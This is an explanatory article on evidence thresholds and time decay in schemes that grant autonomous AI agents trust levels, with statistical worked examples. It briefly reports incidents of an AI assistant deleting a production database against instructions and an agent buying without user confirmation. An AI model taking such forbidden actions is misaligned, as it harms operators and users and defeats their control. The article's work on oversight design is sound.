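# Evidence thresholds and time decay in setting trust levels for autonomous AI agents

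## Trust levels and the rules that change them

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment. An agent may query a database, edit a file, send an email or move money, so whoever runs it, the operator, has to decide which actions it may take without a person's prior approval. Some schemes base this decision on the agent's record, giving it more freedom after it performs well for long enough and less if it performs badly. Two rules shape these schemes: an evidence threshold sets how many results must accumulate before the agent gains any freedom, and time decay makes old results count for less than new ones.

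A retailer might use an agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, checks it against the returns policy, and pays or declines the refund. Staff later mark each action correct or incorrect. Agents make mistakes in this kind of work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a simulated customer-service desk where they could issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models, though another language model judged the violations.

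### Between full access and read-only

According to *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, an article from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, most teams give an agent either full access or read-only access. Neither suits the retailer. With full access, the refund agent can pay any sum to anyone, and a fault may cost a lot before anyone notices. With read-only access, it can find the order and work out the amount, but a member of staff has to finish the case. Telling the agent to be careful can't replace a limit on what it can do. Rabanser and colleagues report that an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

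In practice, the choice is less stark than AWS makes it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026, and four of them asked the user to approve actions at least some of the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts read-only and asks before it edits files or runs commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), although users can switch on automatic approval. Even AWS, in a post for public-sector customers, places most production systems in a middle ground of supervised autonomy "for a long time".

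That middle ground requires human attention, however. Someone who has to approve several hundred refunds a day may stop reading them, and GitLab, which makes software-development tools, warns that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none. GitLab advises widening autonomy in stages (the agent suggests, then acts with approval, then runs alone within limits) and setting a success rate for the agent to reach "over enough instances" before each step. It doesn't specify how many instances are enough.

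### What an agent can do and what it may do

Discussions of agent autonomy tend to conflate four things: what the agent can do, how reliably it does it, how reliable the operator believes it is, and what the operator permits it to do.

Capability is the easiest to measure because benchmarks exist for it. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which helps explain why the two are confused.

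Reliability is a separate property, which Rabanser and colleagues break down into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, the ability to predict one's own failures, and limits on the harm that failures do. Their measure of outcome consistency shows why a success rate alone isn't enough. They ran every task five times, took the share *p* of runs that succeeded, and scored the task (2*p* − 1)², which equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Two refund agents could each be right 90% of the time. If one fails on every foreign-currency refund and only on those, each of its tasks scores 1. If the other errs at random on one refund in ten, its tasks score 0.64 over many runs. The retailer can send foreign-currency cases to a person and trust the first agent with the rest, but it can't do the same with the second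 because any refund might be the one it gets wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues found that across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on a test of general assistance. The study used two benchmarks and a single software set-up for each, so the gap between accuracy and reliability gains could well differ elsewhere.

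Operators do not observe an agent's reliability directly, and their beliefs about it may not match it. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found users significantly less willing to grant permissions once an agent had made a mistake, which is sensible, though one mistake may be weak evidence. Two people in charge of similar work may also grant agents very different amounts of freedom. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of software developers, 53% of respondents gave agents high autonomy in testing and 34% in planning, but ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. Developer and activity together left 70.3% of the variation unexplained, and the survey cannot separate the effect of a developer's temperament from that of, say, using a better agent.

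Users' trust in an agent also changes with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often. They evidently kept watching the agent even when they no longer approved each step.

Finally, an agent's permission level is a decision, and it can differ from the agent's capability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe two systems at ExxonMobil, their employer. The company deliberately keeps both systems one level below what they could do. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could complete repairs unsupervised, but a badly judged repair can corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person approves consequential steps. The second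 helps engineers with oil wells and may only advise, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Permission can also be higher than capability. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with only a calculator can safely run all day without supervision.

A trust scheme is meant to base an agent's permissions on its reliability rather than on the operator's impressions. An *observation* is one recorded action or task whose outcome a person or automated check has judged good or bad. The scheme computes a *trust score* from these observations and uses the score to assign a *trust level*, one of a few ordered levels that each fix what the agent may do without human approval. A move to a higher level is a *promotion*, and a move to a lower one is a *demotion*.

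*Authority* is the set of actions that the surrounding system will actually let the agent carry out. If the retailer's trust level allows refunds up to $50 but the payment system accepts any amount from the agent, then the agent has the authority to refund any amount.

### A complete scheme: graduated autonomy

The AWS article describes a complete scheme of this kind, which it calls graduated autonomy. Each agent has a trust score from 0 to 100, based on only its last 50 actions. The score combines five weighted dimensions. Accuracy (the correctness of completed tasks) counts for 25%. Safety (staying within boundaries and permitted tools), consistency (predictable behaviour) and compliance (reasoning before acting and respecting guardrails) count for 20% each, and efficiency counts for 15%. The score maps onto four trust levels, which AWS calls tiers.

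| Trust level | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | none: every agent starts here | Read and list only |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Write as well; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify; anomalies go to review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access, with an audit afterwards |

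At T1 the refund agent could only look up orders. At T2 it could pay small refunds itself but would need approval for large ones. At T3 it could pay both, while staff investigated unusual ones. At T4 staff would only audit its work afterward.

Under a weighted average, an agent that scored 100 on four dimensions and 0 on safety would still have a trust score of 80, well within the range for T3. AWS therefore adds a safety floor, a minimum safety score that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores. AWS does not give a value for the floor, so whoever sets it decides how strict the rule is. Rabanser and colleagues go further and leave safety out of their overall average. They argue that an average hides an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

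Human judgment also affects the safety dimension, because the rate at which operators reject the agent's proposed actions caps its safety score. A 30% rejection rate, for example, limits safety to 70. If the average uses the capped score, the highest possible trust score is then 94. That is too low for an agent to enter T4 but high enough for it to stay there, provided the safety floor is no higher than 70.

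An agent is promoted only if its score stays above the entry threshold for the entire rolling window. It is demoted immediately if safety drops below its floor or if the system detects an injection, meaning text planted in the agent's input to hijack its behaviour. AWS does not specify how many levels the agent then falls.

Hysteresis is the gap between the score that admits an agent to a trust level and the score that removes it. An agent enters T3 at 76 and leaves when its score falls to 71, the bottom of the range. This five-point gap keeps an agent at T2 while its score varies between 69 and 73. Without it, the agent would repeatedly gain and lose the right to pay large refunds.

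AWS uses a gateway between the agent and its tools to limit what the agent can do at each trust level. The gateway runs outside the agent's process, checks every call against written policies, and blocks any that no policy permits. It also hides tools that the agent's current level doesn't allow, so an agent on probation sees only two. When one agent hands work to another, the lowest trust level in the chain applies, so a restricted agent can't use a trusted agent's permissions.

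This scheme is a design pattern from AWS, which sells the gateway, policy engine and database it runs on. The article reports no data on how well the scheme works, such as trial results, error rates at each level or a comparison with a simpler rule. AWS recommends the weights and boundaries as a starting template but doesn't explain how it chose them.

Relying on one overall score is also open to dispute. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that progression should ordinarily have several dimensions. In its example, a trading agent has qualified to trade small amounts of a few liquid instruments but may not yet use leverage, trade derivatives or transfer funds. Similarly, a refund agent's long run of correct $20 payments is poor evidence that it can be trusted to delete customer accounts on its own, yet at T4 it would have full access. *Intelligent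 AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent can earn standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks through its reputation score, while permissions in high-stakes domains adapt to the risk.

### Counting successes and failures

Whatever dimensions a scheme uses, it must turn a list of outcomes into an estimate. The raw success rate is a poor estimate because it ignores the number of outcomes. It ranks an agent with 5 correct refunds out of 5 above one with 199 out of 200, though few retailers would prefer the first.

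In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed a remedy for online marketplaces that also applies directly to agents. For the refund agent, the method assumes an unknown probability *p* of handling a refund correctly and starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each correct refund multiplies the plausibility of each value by *p*, which favours high values, and each incorrect one multiplies it by 1 − *p*, which favours low ones. After *s* successes and *f* failures, rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the Beta distribution, written Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1).

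The two added ones amount to a notional success and a notional failure entered in the record before the agent starts work. The mean of the curve is (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2), and its width shows how uncertain the estimate still is. Jøsang and Ismail work through a record of seven good outcomes and one bad, which gives Beta(8, 2) and a mean of 0.8. (They call 0.8 the most likely value; strictly it is the average, and the curve peaks at 0.875.)

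| Correct | Incorrect | Raw success rate | Mean | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| 700 | 100 | 87.5% | 0.87 | 0.01 |

The last three records have the same raw rate, but the spread shows that they deserve very different levels of confidence. Of the two agents above, the one with 5 out of 5 gets a mean of 0.86 and the one with 199 out of 200 gets 0.99, so the agent with the longer record correctly ranks higher.

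The method also works well on short records, unlike the usual textbook margin of error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of 3 to 100 test results. In the small sets, only Bayesian intervals, which include those from the Beta model, and the Wilson interval, which uses a corrected formula, contained the true rate about as often as they should. However, the simulation drew its true rates from a specified starting distribution, which favors a Bayesian method when its starting assumption matches that distribution.

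Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* applies the model to AI agents and keeps a separate Beta record for each agent in each category of work, all starting from Beta(1, 1). The refund agent's good record on refunds would therefore not count when it first tried to change a delivery address, which partly answers the objection to a single score.

The model assumes that every refund is an equally hard test, that *p* stays constant, and that the verdicts of correct and incorrect are accurate. None of these assumptions is quite true of a working agent, and the curve does not show when they fail.

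Before a retailer can run a scheme on such a record, it still has to decide how much evidence a promotion requires and how long that evidence stays valid. AWS uses the same number for both, requiring the score to hold up across 50 actions and dropping each action from the score once 50 newer ones have followed it. Fifty is not obviously right for either purpose. Under the Beta model, even 50 correct refunds out of 50 leave about a 7% chance that the agent's true success rate is below 95%. The basic model also doesn't account for time, so a refund the agent handled correctly last winter counts as much as one it handled this morning.

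## How many observations a promotion needs

Suppose the retailer will promote any agent that handles at least 95% of refunds correctly. One candidate has 18 correct refunds out of 18, and another has 379 out of 398. The Beta model gives both a mean of 0.95 (19/20 and 380/400). A rule based only on the mean would promote both or neither, although the second agent has more than twenty times as much evidence.

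The retailer can distinguish the two agents with a *lower bound*, a success rate that an agent's true rate exceeds with a stated confidence. Under the Beta model, the 95% lower bound is the point on the curve with 5% of the probability below it. For the first agent the curve is Beta(19, 1), and the probability that the true rate lies below *x* is *x*¹⁹. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *x* = 0.05^(1/19), or about 0.85. The same calculation for the second agent requires a computer and gives about 0.93. There is a 14% chance that the first agent's true error rate is above one refund in ten, and practically no chance that the second agent's is. Neither lower bound reaches 95%, so a retailer that wants to be confident that an agent meets its target would promote neither yet.

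Schachter guards against short records by measuring uncertainty as well as the mean. An agent may act alone in a category only if its mean is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is at most 0.15. For a clean record of *n* approvals, the uncertainty equals 2/(*n* + 2), so the agent needs at least 12 approvals. This minimum is lenient, because the 95% lower bound after 12 approvals out of 12 is only 0.79. It helps that Schachter also weighs the stakes of each action separately and can still send a risky one to a person.

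### How long a clean record has to be

One way to set a *minimum-observation requirement*, the evidence threshold for promotion, is to ask how long a clean record an unworthy agent could produce by luck. If an agent succeeds with probability *R* each time, and one outcome doesn't affect the next, its chance of *n* successes in a row is *Rⁿ*. To show a success rate of *R* with confidence *C*, the operator needs a record so long that an agent at exactly *R* would match it with probability no greater than 1 − *C*:

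*Rⁿ* ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln *R*

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study of self-driving cars, use this formula to work out how far a car must drive without failure. For the refund agent, showing a 99% success rate with 95% confidence requires ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 clean observations after rounding up. Showing 99.9% requires 2,995. Each cut in the failure rate by a factor of ten therefore makes the record about ten times as long. (The Beta model needs one observation fewer because it starts with a notional success.)

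Kalra and Paddock also give a version of the formula for records that contain failures. The table applies both versions at 95% confidence.

| Success rate to show | Observations if none fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Solving the same formula for the failure rate gives the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence after *n* clean observations. That rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* for long records. Fifty clean pass-or-fail trials, the length of AWS's window, rule out only failure rates above about 5.8%.

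A strict requirement also excludes good agents. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% comfortably exceeds the 99% target, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 refunds without a mistake. Even an agent with a 99.9% success rate would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The retailer can improve those odds by allowing one or two failures and collecting the longer record given in the table.

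Only observations with a verdict count towards these totals. If staff check 20 refunds a day, the retailer needs 15 working days to collect 299 observations and 150 to collect 2,995, however many refunds the agent pays in that time.

### The cost of checking after every action

All these numbers apply when the operator decides in advance how many observations to collect and checks the record once, after collecting them. The software that runs a trust scheme usually recalculates after every action and promotes the agent as soon as its record meets the threshold. This gives a mediocre agent many more chances to be promoted by luck.

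If a rule promotes agents after 50 successes in a row, an agent that fails one action in twenty has a 7.7% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of qualifying on any given 50 actions. If the operator divides the record into separate blocks of 50 and judges each block once, the agent needs an average of about 650 actions (50/0.077) to complete a block without a failure.

Constant checking is much more generous, because a run may start anywhere. Write *E*ᵣ for the average number of actions needed to reach a run of *r* successes, and *p* for the success rate. To reach *r*, the agent must first reach *r* − 1 and then take one more action, which either completes the run or, with probability 1 − *p*, sends the agent back to the start. So

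*E*ᵣ = *E*ᵣ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*ᵣ, which rearranges to *E*ᵣ = (*E*ᵣ₋₁ + 1)/*p*.

Applying this 50 times from *E*₀ = 0 gives (1/*p*⁵⁰ − 1)/(1 − *p*), or about 240 actions when *p* is 0.95. An agent that handles 100 refunds a day and gets 5% of them wrong would therefore earn its promotion within three days, on average.

An agent with a success rate of exactly 99% has a 5% chance of passing a single test of 299 clean observations, as intended. If it can start again after each failure, it passes after about 1,900 actions on average. Requiring a longer run delays this but doesn't prevent it, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass if it can retry forever. The requirement of 299 keeps its stated confidence only if the agent can't retry after a failure.

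The same error appears in milder forms. Suppose the retailer plans to collect 299 clean refunds, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 473 because the table allows one failure at that length. Each table entry is correct on its own, but an agent with a true success rate of exactly 99% now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### Tests that allow repeated checking

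The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts and divide the permitted error between them. If the retailer allows ten attempts and wants at most a 5% overall chance of wrongly passing an agent at 99%, each attempt may contribute 0.5%. By the formula, each attempt then requires 528 clean observations. This method is easy to explain and audit, but it wastes evidence because an agent that fails on its 500th refund starts the next attempt from zero.

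In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which generally needs fewer observations. The operator chooses one success rate that is too low for promotion and one that is good enough, then calculates after each observation how many times more likely the agent's record is under the higher rate than under the lower one. This ratio starts at 1. If the rates are 95% and 99%, each correct refund multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each incorrect one multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. The operator promotes the agent if the ratio reaches 20 and turns it down if the ratio falls to 1/20. An agent with no mistakes is promoted after 73 refunds, and each mistake adds about 39 to the number of correct refunds it needs.

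The operator can check this product as often as it likes. For an agent whose true rate is 95%, the average multiplier per refund is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and can't go into debt. That gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts, so the agent has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever earning promotion. For an agent worse than 95%, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is smaller still.

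| True success rate | Chance of promotion | Average observations before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.8% | 80 |
| 97% | 35% | 149 |
| 99% | 97% | 114 |

A test of fixed size that keeps both kinds of error below 5% needs 181 observations and allows four failures. Wald's test is therefore faster on average, particularly with bad agents, whose failures tend to show up early. An agent at 97% (the middle row) takes the longest to judge and may pass or fail, because the test only compares how well 95% and 99% fit the results. A retailer that doesn't want an agent at 97% has to raise the lower of the two rates, which brings them closer together and makes every decision slower.

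An operator who prefers a running estimate to a yes-or-no verdict can use *always-valid* confidence bounds. These give a lower bound at any moment during the agent's work, and the chance that the bound is ever wrong is at most 5%. One construction uses the same fair game but replaces the single good rate of 99% with an average over every rate from 0 to 1. It then rejects any possible true rate against which the product has reached 20.

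Because of this freedom, an agent needs 984 clean observations under that construction, rather than 299, before its lower bound reaches 99%. The operator can reduce this to 449 by deciding in advance to test only whether the success rate exceeds 99%, using a version that averages over rates between 99% and 100%. Either version is safe to use in an automatic promotion rule, unlike the ordinary lower bound, provided that the agent's true success rate stays constant.

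### Weighting the evidence by risk

So far every observation has counted equally, though a correct $20 refund surely proves less than a correct $2,000 one. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) builds this idea into a promotion rule. SAFEFLOW is a protocol that controls which information an agent may see and act on. It numbers its trust levels in reverse, so level 0 is the most trusted. It also assigns a level to every piece of information, with lower numbers for more sensitive material.

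The rule starts from Beta(1, 1), the same even-handed starting point as in Jøsang and Ismail's method, and looks at the agent's last 100 operations. An operation without a violation adds to the success side and a violation adds to the failure side. The amount added depends on the level *L* of the information involved:

*w* = *c* · *e*^(−*kL*)

where *c* and *k* are positive constants. Operations on sensitive information thus count for more in both directions. If the mean of the resulting Beta curve exceeds a threshold, for which Li and colleagues give 0.98 as an example, a separate verifier, itself a language model, moves the agent up one level. For a jump of two or more levels the window must grow to 150 or 200 operations, or beyond.

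A threshold of 0.98 is less demanding than it sounds because it applies to the mean. If every operation has a weight of 1, a clean record of *s* operations gives a mean of (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2), which passes 0.98 at *s* = 49. The 95% lower bound at that point is only 0.94. The mean also stays just above the threshold with one violation in 100 operations, or three in 200.

The number of operations needed then depends heavily on *c* and *k*. The paper's experimental settings give values for the prior and the window, but not for these two. A clean record passes once its weights add up to more than 48, so five clean operations would be enough at an average weight of 10. If *c* and *k* both equal 1, however, an operation on level-2 information weighs 0.14. The agents in the paper's experiments began at level 2, where the protocol hides more sensitive information. A hundred clean operations at that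 level would add up to at most 14, and the agent could never earn a promotion.

Weighting also makes the Beta curve narrower than the record justifies, because counting one important success as ten observations does not make it ten independent pieces of evidence. An operator who wants both weights and a minimum number of observations could use the weights to decide how serious a failure is, and apply the minimum to the unweighted count.

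Li and colleagues report that, in 332 scenarios with deceptive web pages, apps and system prompts, ten models took unsafe actions between 56% and 79% of the time without SAFEFLOW and never with it. These tests compared agents with and without the entire system, including its information controls and verifier. They did not vary the promotion threshold or the weights, so the results are not evidence that 0.98 is a good choice.

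### Weeks instead of counts

Other schemes require an agent to spend a minimum time at one level before promotion to the next. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) has four trust levels named after job titles. An Intern only reads and reports, a Junior recommends actions for a person to approve, a Senior acts and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal works autonomously within its domain. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior before it can move up. It also needs accuracy above 95% to become a Senior and above 99% to become a Principal. Each promotion also requires a record free of critical incidents, a security check, evidence of business value and approval from named people.

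The framework lists automated refunds within limits as work for a Senior, so the retailer's agent would need at least six weeks. The strength of the evidence from those weeks depends on how much the agent does. An agent that makes five recommendations each working day has made 100 after four weeks. If staff accept 96 of them, it meets the 95% requirement, but the lower confidence bound on its acceptance rate is only about 91%. For the step to Principal, an agent would need between seven and eight checked actions every working day for eight weeks, all without error, to show a 99% success rate with 95% confidence. At two a day, eight weeks without an error would rule out only failure rates above 3.7%.

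The Cloud Security Alliance describes a healthcare IT team that took an agent through the first two levels and found that people approved more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The Alliance does not say how many recommendations that figure is based on, so readers cannot tell whether the agent had earned a promotion.

Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* uses a shorter period, requiring seven days of observation before promotion. It gives agents a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which can rise by no more than 50 points a day. A new agent with verified credentials and a human sponsor starts at 600 and needs 700 for the next level. It could gain those 100 points in two days, so the seven-day rule sets the minimum wait. The daily cap matters more for an agent that returns from quarantine at 300, which needs at least eight days to reach 700.

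The part of this score for completed tasks starts at 1,000 points and loses 100 for each failure. Taken literally, this rule favors agents that attempt fewer tasks. An agent that fails 10 tasks out of 1,000 loses all 1,000 points, while one that fails 2 out of 20 keeps 800, although its failure rate is ten times as high. An agent that attempts only three easy tasks in its first week and fails none keeps the full 1,000. The guide sets no minimum number of tasks to prevent this.

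Calendar minimums expose an agent to more varied cases and give mistakes time to surface, which a count alone cannot ensure. A fast agent could process 299 refunds in an afternoon, and they might all be returns of the same faulty kettle. Over several weeks, it would also handle refunds from weekends, a sale and the end of the month. Some mistakes would also have time to come to light, since a customer who received too little may complain only when the bank statement arrives. A count is still needed for statistical weight, so a sensible rule would require both, for example 299 checked refunds and at least four weeks. Neither the Cloud Security Alliance nor Microsoft explains how it chose its number of weeks or days.

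The requirement of no critical incidents should be treated with particular caution, because even fairly dangerous agents rarely cause them. An agent that causes one every eight weeks on average still has a 37% chance of completing its eight weeks as a Senior without any. At 95% confidence, eight weeks without a critical incident rule out only agents that cause one more often than once every 19 days on average.

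### Failures too rare to count

The retailer can work out how rare a severe failure must be. Suppose each refund the agent pays on its own saves $2 of staff time, and a severe failure, such as paying a fraudster's entire list of fake claims, costs $200,000. Autonomy then pays for itself only if such failures happen less than once in 100,000 refunds. To show this with 95% confidence, the retailer needs almost 300,000 refunds without a severe failure. At 300 refunds a day, all of them checked, that takes nearly three years.

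Self-driving cars pose the same problem on a larger scale. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

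That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars do cause some but are 20% safer than human drivers, about 5 billion miles of driving give only an even chance of demonstrating the difference. An 80% chance requires 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars around 500 years. The safer the cars become, the longer it takes to measure their safety, because failures provide most of the information. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish whether the cars are safe before they go on sale. They recommend adding simulation, focused tests and pilot projects, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

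One response is to count crashes, which are more common than deaths. Bishop (2016) suggested this in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. He argued that crashes should remain a fair guide to deaths because seat belts and air bags would still protect people in a driverless car. By his reading of the RAND figures, a hundred cars would need to drive only 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock's own figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million miles in total, which is also feasible.

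A retailer could similarly count near misses, such as attempted payments that the gateway blocked. This helps if severe failures start the same way as minor ones and then go further, as bad crashes do, but not if they have a different cause. For example, no number of correctly calculated refunds would show whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message.

This difficulty predates self-driving cars. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for critical systems in civil aircraft. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is more reasonable than it looks. But nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about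 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that has run for a period *t*₀ without failure. If the tester started with no relevant knowledge, the probability that the system will run for a further time *t* without failure is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After a thousand hours without failure, the probability of another thousand is therefore only one half. The Beta model gives almost the same answer for the refund agent. After 50 clean refunds, the probability that the next 50 will also be clean is 51/101, just over half.

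Evidence from other agents adds only limited confidence in a new one. If a vendor's last five agents all proved safe enough, and the retailer knows nothing else, the expected chance that the sixth will be safe is 6/7. This estimate is also too generous, because it assumes that the sixth agent resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. They found that combining such evidence with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. After a test of feasible length, a tester can be confident that software is extremely reliable only if they strongly believed it was beforehand.

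According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### Starting from what the operator already knows

Someone who designed the refund system might object that the retailer already knows something about the risk. If the payment system can pay only the original buyer, a fraudster's list of new bank accounts isn't much of a threat, and requiring 300,000 refunds to prove it seems unreasonable. Reliability researchers use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to take such knowledge into account cautiously. The assessor needs to state only one prior belief with a number attached, rather than a complete curve of prior beliefs, and the method then uses the most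 pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

Let *θ* be the assessor's confidence, before any testing, that the system cannot fail in this way at all. The remaining 1 − *θ* could lie anywhere. The worst case puts all of it just above the failure rate *f* that the retailer wants to rule out, because such a system is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After *n* clean observations, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds *f* is then at most

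(1 − *θ*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ].

For a failure rate of one in 100,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 75,000 clean refunds to reduce their doubt to 5%. One who starts at 80% needs about 156,000. At 50% the number is 294,000, only slightly fewer than the 300,000 the retailer needed without any prior knowledge.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) support this kind of reasoning in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article. They argue that good engineering practice is evidence that a system may be free of faults, rather than evidence that it fails less than once in some given number of hours, and that acknowledging this would be particularly useful for systems with long lives. The formula shows why. A system that cannot fail will survive any amount of use, so the assessor's confidence that the system will survive never falls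 below *θ*, whereas under complete ignorance it sinks towards zero as use increases.

However, the reply depends heavily on *θ*, and somebody has to justify that number. Littlewood and Strigini complain that engineers have collected little hard evidence on how often recommended practices, or even formal proofs, deliver the promised results. A high *θ* may be reasonable for a payment system with a short list of fixed rules, but it is much harder to defend for the language model inside the agent, which may respond differently to two messages with the same meaning. A single severe failure reduces *θ* to zero, because it proves that the system can fail. The pessimistic assumption about everything else then leaves the assessor with no useful bound.

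Littlewood and Strigini observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but that doubts about the test itself then become the limit. If the program that checks the refunds misses one severe failure in ten, running it a million more times won't reveal the ones it overlooks. They also reject the idea, which other writers had attributed to them, that no one can demonstrate reliability beyond some fixed level. The limit depends on the system, the claim being made about it and the evidence its owners can realistically gather. Their original article allowed for setting a lower requirement at first when the evidence falls short, and for openly treating that decision as one about acceptable risk.

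It is usually cheaper for the retailer to limit the damage than to collect more observations. If the payment system refuses any refund above $50, a wrong refund loses at most $50, and saving $2 per refund covers the losses as long as fewer than one refund in 25 goes wrong. The retailer can show that with 74 clean observations. The cap doesn't limit other kinds of harm, such as sending one customer's address to another, so each of those needs its own limit.

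## How older evidence loses weight

An agent that handled refunds well last winter may handle them badly today. Jøsang and Ismail expected sellers in online marketplaces to change in the same way, and they added a *forgetting factor*, λ, between 0 and 1, to the Beta model. Each new observation enters at full weight and multiplies the weight of every earlier one by λ. At λ = 1 every observation keeps its full weight, and at λ = 0 only the latest one counts.

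The operator can store two running totals instead of the whole history: *S*, the weighted total of successes, and *F*, the weighted total of failures. A success changes them to λ*S* + 1 and λ*F*, and a failure changes them to λ*S* and λ*F* + 1. The estimated success rate is still (*S* + 1) / (*S* + *F* + 2).

*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives an example with λ = 0.5. Five successes in a row produce *S* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.94. The estimate is then 0.75, compared with 0.86 in the ordinary Beta model. If the sixth action fails, *S* falls to 0.97, *F* becomes 1, and the estimate drops to just under 0.5, compared with 0.75 in the ordinary model.

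### Half-life and the limit on evidence

An observation followed by *n* newer ones has weight λⁿ. Its *half-life*, the number of newer observations needed to halve its weight, is ln 2 / (−ln λ). At λ = 0.98, the half-life is about 34 observations, and a failure keeps 13% of its weight after 100 more observations.

The sum of all the weights is the *effective evidence*, which can be read as a number of fresh observations. If the sum is *E* now, it will be λ*E* + 1 after the next observation. It stops growing when these two are equal, so its limit is

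*E* = 1/(1 − λ)

At λ = 0.98, an agent's effective evidence is limited to 50 refunds, so 10,000 correct refunds in a row count for no more than 50 at full weight. This also limits the success rate the agent can demonstrate, however long it works without a mistake.

| λ | Half-life (observations) | Limit on effective evidence | Highest possible 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 | 0.76 |
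| 0.98 | 34 | 50 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 | 0.97 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 | 0.997 |

Jøsang and Ismail noticed that λ determines the highest rating an agent can reach. ElSalamouny and colleagues proved the corresponding limit on certainty. They equate λ = 0.9 with eight ordinary observations, but their own formula gives ten. The limit applies to every use of the method, including for an agent's beliefs about facts. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (2025) suggests a factor of 0.99 for those beliefs, so none can rest on more than 100 observations' worth of evidence.

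Effective evidence is a cautious measure. If the agent's success rate never changes, its weighted success rate at λ = 0.98 fluctuates as much as a plain average of 99 observations, because old outcomes still smooth out some of the noise. The Beta curve is calculated as if there were 50 observations, so it is wider than necessary for a perfectly stable agent. The extra width roughly allows for the possibility that the agent has changed.

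### Five rules called decay

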